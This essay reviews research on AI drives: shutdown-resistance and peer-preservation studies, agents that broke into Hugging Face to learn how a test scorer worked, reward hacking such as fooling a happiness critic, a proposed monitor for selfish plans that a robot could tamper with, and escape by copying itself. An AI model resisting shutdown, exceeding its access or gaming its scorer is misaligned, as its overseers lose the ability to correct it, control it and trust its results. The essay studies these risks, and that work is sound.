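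The bias remained even when keeping the old system was a security risk. It grew when the two systems were presented as competitors and shrank when the new one was presented as a continuation of the old, or when the models had longer to reason. People defending their own jobs behave in much the same way, so a model that has learned to write like someone in a given role would show this pattern too. Unlike the result of the maths experiment, though, this one can't be explained by an interrupted task.

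Yang's overview, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, describes reports that some models also shield other models from shutdown, often with no explicit incentive. An agent's own hunger or pain would give it no reason to do this unless it expected something in return.

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found only two studies of self-preservation that suited its purposes, and rated both as weak support. In the first, 16 models faced a crisis in which they could keep pursuing their goal only through a harmful act, and some justified the act by citing their value to the organisation. In the second, a model behaved differently when it thought that training might change its values, but much less so when the researchers removed the explicit information about that threat. The review concludes that such conspicuous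 scenarios can't show whether a model is preserving itself as a means to a goal or following simpler patterns that the scenario triggers.

### What the chimpanzee experiments suggest

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had made a broader complaint the year before in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced memorable anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, but when he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

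Summerfield and colleagues find several faults in AI research: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and words such as "pretend" that presuppose what the research should prove. They think shutdown tests give models contradictory instructions. If someone told a model to recommend one dessert and also told it that another was better, it might waver between them, and nobody would be alarmed. They suggest rerunning the tests with a harmless cover story like this one. They also compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to play a murderer is little evidence of how he behaves after the show.

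The criticism applies well to the Sugarscape-style study. The study did include comparisons, such as the safe route and the sentence about a game, but six trials are few, and "survival instinct" is only one of several ways to describe what the agents did. The criticism applies less well to the later shutdown tests, which ran many thousands of trials and varied the instructions systematically. A model that disregards an explicit prohibition in 97 per cent of trials is not wavering. The comparison with an actor is also less reassuring when the agent has real tools, because an agent that controls a building's chargers could do damage while playing a role.

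Summerfield and colleagues accept that models could learn to scheme from human text or from badly specified rewards, and say that this is why the evidence should be better. They warn that accepting weak evidence because the stakes are so high invites groupthink and could make the field lose its credibility.

### Curiosity about a scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

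The agents' interest in how they would be scored sounds like curiosity, but knowing this would also help them score well. Yudkowsky and Soares's ideal planner would investigate the scorer too, if it expected the information to be worth more than the effort. The agents' choice of subject favours the second explanation, because a curious agent would have found plenty of other unfamiliar things to explore on another company's computers, while a scorer is of special interest to an agent that wants a high score. It would help to know whether the agents lost interest once the information could no longer affect their results. Alternatively, training may have rewarded attention to scorers so often that the agents came to find them worth investigating for their own sake, much as agents in a maze collected keys even after they had run out of chests.

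### Imitation, instructions or an acquired drive

Most of these results could arise because the models are imitating what people do in similar situations, following their instructions as best they can, or acting on a drive acquired in training.

Instruction-following best explains the shutdown results, since compliance rose from 7 to 100 per cent as the instructions became clearer. It explains the other results poorly. The two starving agents had no instructions to carry out. In the game with pain, the models that gave up points were departing from the goal they had been given. No instruction told the 23 models to favour whichever system they happened to be.

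Imitation explains more of the behaviour, including why agents reproduced without being asked, why one apologised before attacking, and why the bias against replacement depended on the role a model was playing. Masumori and Ikegami think the survival behaviour comes from human text, which is full of people and animals trying to stay alive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that written examples can have this effect. Researchers trained a model on single replies that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In longer conversations, the model then argued against being shut down or replaced, pointing to the unfinished work and the knowledge of its users that would be lost. In one conversation it argued clearly for its own continuation but didn't refuse or deceive anybody.

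Imitation is weak as an explanation because it fits almost any behavior. Human writing contains people who kill for food and people who give away their last meal, so imitation could account for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku equally well. To explain why one model attacks and another shares, we need to know what else their developers trained them to do. Imitation also does not easily explain a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human ratings. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts this finding. If the models were only imitating human text, the later training should have made no difference, unless it taught them to play a more human-like character.

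An acquired drive would explain that finding, and it is the explanation that matters most for Byrnes's argument. But a drive for energy or survival should appear in more than one situation and persist when the wording changes, and so far the behaviour has mostly done neither. No one has connected the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the model's energy supply or continued operation. The Qwen study notes that a preference for staying on in its test doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

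Both explanations can be true, since a model could acquire the drive by imitating people who want to live. The difference still matters in practice to anyone who puts a language model in charge of the delivery robot. If the robot takes the spare card because it is imitating a desperate machine, describing its situation differently may be enough to stop it. LeCun's robot would take the card however its engineers described the building, because its planner would still predict a flat battery without it.

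## Whether social drives and fixed rules can hold the other drives in check

LeCun wants to give machines other drives besides hunger, which would keep a hungry robot from taking the spare card. He listed several in August 2025, in reply to a proposal by Hinton.

### Obedient machines and motherly ones

*'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports Hinton's prediction that smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Hinton doesn't think people can keep such machines subservient forever. He wants developers to give them maternal instincts instead, because a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expects most machines with these instincts to keep them even if they could remove them, because they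 wouldn't want people to die.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called this a simplified version of his own approach, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Under that approach, a system can act only to achieve the goals people give it, and only within fixed guardrails. These include submission to humans, empathy, and many low-level rules, such as not running people over or swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife. He compares the guardrails to animal instincts. He had lectured on the idea at Harvard the year before, in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024).

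Both men want machines to care about people, but they disagree about obedience. A baby controls its mother only through her concern for it. She gets up when it cries, but she also takes scissors away from it even if it protests. A motherly robot might likewise refuse to switch itself off if it thought its caretaker would come to harm without it. LeCun's robot is supposed to submit, though it's unclear from his list what it should do when submission and empathy conflict.

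Hinton's reason for expecting the instinct to last applies to bad instincts too. A robot that cared about people in some distorted way would also want to keep caring that way, so it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

### What a fixed rule can stop

Engineers could write "don't run people over" as one more cost, but then enough parcels would outweigh it. The stricter option is for the planner to reject any plan that breaks the rule, however well it scores otherwise:

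choose the plan with the lowest cost for which P(running someone over) ≤ ε

The limit ε can't be zero, because every trip down a busy corridor carries some risk, so the robot would never move. If ε is one in a million per trip and the robot makes 100 trips a day, it should hit someone at most once every 27 years on average. A strict rule has an advantage over a penalty because no amount of hunger would make the robot accept a higher risk.

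The rule works only if the robot's world model predicts accidents correctly, and it forbids only running people over, so the robot could still take the spare card. If engineers added a rule against taking cards, the robot could persuade the caretaker to leave the charging room unlocked.

Submission to humans could cover cases that nobody thought to list, but it is much harder to specify. If it means obeying every order the robot hears, a hungry robot has a reason to avoid hearing orders. If it means doing what people would want, the engineers need a way to score what people want, which they would also need for empathy.

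### One agent with food and one without

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building machines with vulnerable bodies, in the hope that a machine with something to lose could come to care about others in the same position. A body is vulnerable in this sense if the agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested what it takes for one needy agent to help another. They based their simplest simulation on brown capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. One agent, the Possessor, has the food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at each step high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 unless the agent eats. At every step the Possessor either eats or passes food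 to the Partner. The run ends after 2,000 steps, or sooner if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor has a homeostatic reward, which it earns when its drive falls. The drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In two of the four conditions, Yoshida and Man added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's, at half weight:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

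They trained 20 Possessors in each condition.

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shared |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely shared |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was low |

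Suppose the Possessor is full and the Partner is hungry. Passing the food instead of eating it gives the Possessor a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, which adds 0.29 to its expected drive at the next step. If only its own hunger counts, it should never pass. With the link, the Partner's hunger also counts, at a weight of 0.5, so feeding the Partner removes 0.5 × 2.94, or 1.47, and passing is better. Over one step, any weight above 0.1 would be enough.

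A full Possessor had no selfish reason to feed the Partner, even though the run ended if the Partner starved. It earned nothing more by staying full, so it lost nothing when the run stopped. The simulation therefore doesn't represent a robot that needs its caretaker alive to plug it in. Such a robot would have a selfish reason to keep its caretaker healthy, and perhaps to stop him from leaving.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two simulations with moving agents. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents roamed an open field, and an agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until the other fed it. Accidents could also disable either agent without warning. These bodies were vulnerable in Man and Damasio's sense, and each agent might need the other's help later, yet agents without the link didn't learn to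 help.

### What the agents learned and what the researchers wrote

In those experiments the software gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man then made the Possessor infer that level from the Partner's "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the Partner's energy. Both agents had the same network, so the Possessor learned to recover its own energy level from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's.

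In the row of five squares, Possessors that could see the Partner's expression but had no link kept the pair alive for about 300 to 370 steps on average. A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so these Possessors were probably letting it starve. With full empathy and a trained decoder, the average was over 2,600 steps. With a decoder full of random numbers, it was still over 1,100. Yoshida and Man didn't expect the random decoder to do this well and say the result needs further study.

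The Possessor learned to recognise hunger in another agent, but the researchers wrote the link that made that hunger matter to it, including the link's weight of 0.5. An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), calls the link hypothetical and concludes that sharing requires some motive beyond an agent's own homeostasis. The results are good evidence that such a link can work once someone writes it, but they don't show how to write one for people, since a robot can't learn to read a caretaker's face by monitoring its own battery.

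The simulations also never made the Possessor choose between feeding itself and feeding the Partner. Food never ran out, so it could feed itself first and the Partner a moment later. If both were hungry and there was only one meal, a weight of 0.5 would make the Possessor eat the meal itself.

We can give the delivery robot the same link. Over 30 nights, relying on the caretaker causes it 150 units of discomfort, and taking the card causes it 20. If his distress counts half as much as its own, the robot would leave the card alone only if losing it caused him more than 260 units of distress. That is more than the robot suffers in two and a half nights with a flat battery. A missing card probably wouldn't upset him that much, and he might never notice it was gone.

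### A score for human happiness

The Possessor could relieve the Partner's distress only by feeding it. A capable robot could make a person look content in other ways, and these are the basis of Byrnes's main objection to LeCun's social drives.

In his 2023 post, Byrnes guessed at how engineers might build these drives. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, or whether one of them is praising the robot or in pain. Engineers would train a neural network to predict the ratings, then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

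Suppose the robot straps people to beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin. They are delirious, feel no pain, and thank the robot for keeping the drip running. The network could give this scene the highest score on every question. The robot might also discover that films of happy people score well, then edit the films until odd textures pushed the score higher than any real person could. It could then have a reason to stop anyone who wanted to turn the film off.

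The critic adds further error because it has to rate plans unlike anything the robot has tried. The planner looks for the plan with the best rating, so it tends to choose one that the critic overrates. Suppose all the available plans are equally good and the critic's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 10 units. On average, the top-rated of ten plans will then seem about 15 units better than it is, and the top-rated of a thousand about 32 units better. A robot that can think of more plans is therefore more likely to be badly wrong about the one it chooses.

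Byrnes thinks a failure of this general kind is likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect the good outcome. He allows that the robot might not buy heroin, since its learned values might count against the plan, as people's do.

One reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module would probably receive the world model's summary of a scene rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the network harder to fool. It would also make the ratings harder to produce, because people would have to judge internal states they can't interpret. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its summaries may change while the cost module stays fixed.

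#### A monitor for selfish plans

A reply from the same month, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed adding an Altruism Controller to LeCun's H-JEPA design. The controller would record how much the social and self-interested drives normally contribute to each kind of plan. For example, saving power might dominate the plan for a single arm movement, but making people happy should dominate the plan for a whole day. If saving power dominated a day's plan, the controller would either make the robot plan again or adjust the part that proposes plans.

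The controller might well catch the robot with the spare card, because that plan concerns only the battery. It would not stop the heroin plan, because that plan scores well on the social drives. According to the reply, the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it, but no other practical approach comes with a guarantee either.

It also suggests training parts of the critic to check whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other fields. Byrnes answered that he wouldn't know what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinion of those standards mattered.

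### Correcting the reward as you go

Silver and Sutton would rely less on getting the reward right at the start, because their system would keep adjusting the reward based on how satisfied users are. In a podcast example that Byrnes quotes in his 2025 response, Silver describes an AI that is supposed to support human well-being but starts to make too many paperclips. The AI detects that people are distressed and changes what it is optimising before it paves over the world. Silver added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

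Engineers already correct agents in much the same way. In the video game Coast Runners, an agent steering a boat collected points by going in circles while the boat was on fire. Its designers could respond by rewarding progress along the course and retraining it. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for some time, but he thinks it will fail when agents can foresee the correction and plan around it.

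If satisfaction counts towards the reward, the agent can also raise its score by pressuring people into giving good ratings or by altering them so that they show less distress. The Possessor's decoder has the same weakness because it reads the Partner's expression, not its actual hunger.

Feedback is most useful against harms that build up slowly and visibly, such as a growing heap of paperclips. It is least useful when a single success puts the agent out of people's reach, for example if it copies itself to another company's computers. People's distress could still change the original's reward, but the copy would already be running elsewhere.

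### Helping one person at another's expense

Even a robot that served its owner perfectly could cause problems for other people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one simulated person, the user, while a second, the bystander, went about their own business. The assistant and both people shared a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help reach it. Nothing in either reward concerned the bystander.

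They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less.

| What the assistant could do | Increased the user's empowerment | Served the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
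| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any loss, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could score about 50 per cent. This makes the figures in the upper rows hard to interpret, but the 96 per cent figure is clearer. Assistants that served the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. When calculating the user's options, the other assistants assumed that the bystander moved randomly, so they had less reason to freeze anyone.

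Some assistants did harm without using force. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal itself. Another left a bystander boxed into a corner because the user never needed to go there.

These assistants had no hunger, pain or curiosity, and no drive to dominate. They took control of one person solely to be useful to another. Hinton's proposal faces a similar difficulty, because a mother may push other people's children aside to protect her own. A motherly robot would be safe for everyone only if it cared for everyone as its own child.

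Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander gained in 52 per cent of them and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much each person counts, as Yoshida and Man did when they chose 0.5, and there is no agreed way to do this.

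### Designing the reward function

Byrnes thinks people have hardly begun to study what a reward function should contain. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on the question and the rest on how to maximise whatever reward someone has chosen. His example of the difficulty is a penalty for lying. In practice it is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because it applies only when somebody detects the lie, though a penalty for lying sounds much better.

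Byrnes looks for answers in the built-in rewards of the human brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this approach. It describes one system in the brain that learns and another, mostly hardwired, that steers what the first one learns. Byrnes admits that humans are only limited evidence that the approach would work for machines, because human kindness may depend on growing up in a human body among other people.

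His latest proposal, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), combines two rewards. The sympathy reward makes an agent feel good when someone it likes is happy. On its own, this reward leads to the outcome described earlier, with people strapped to beds. The approval reward makes an agent feel good when someone it admires thinks well of it. In people, he believes, this reward grows into pride in being honest or helpful, and into respect for what others want for themselves. Normal people, for example, don't force their friends onto a heroin drip, even though they want them to be happy.

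The two rewards have to be balanced, because sympathy has no effect if it is too weak and overrides everything else if it is too strong. Byrnes thinks there should be a workable range but doesn't know where it lies. Yoshida and Man's simulations can't help find that range, because the Possessor had no way to make the Partner happy against its will.

The agent must also recognise who deserves its sympathy. It will treat any people it leaves out as most of us treat bacteria, and if it sympathises with teddy bears, it may give them resources that people need.

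Byrnes was long unsure whether the desire for approval would still restrain an agent far more powerful than the people around it. Much human honesty seems to depend on at least a slim chance of getting caught, and a superintelligent liar might have no such chance. It could also brainwash people into admiring it. But people can take pride in honesty even when nobody is watching. Byrnes doesn't mind annoying someone by disagreeing with them, but he hates the thought of being caught in a lie, even one that wouldn't bother them. He concludes that this pride can survive a large difference in power, but only if engineers produce it in the right way.

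He is wary of having an agent learn its virtues from the approval of particular people, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He would rather start with an agent that hates confusion and loves understanding, and let that develop into pride in sharing the truth. He thinks his own honesty developed this way, though he is still unsure about parts of the mechanism.
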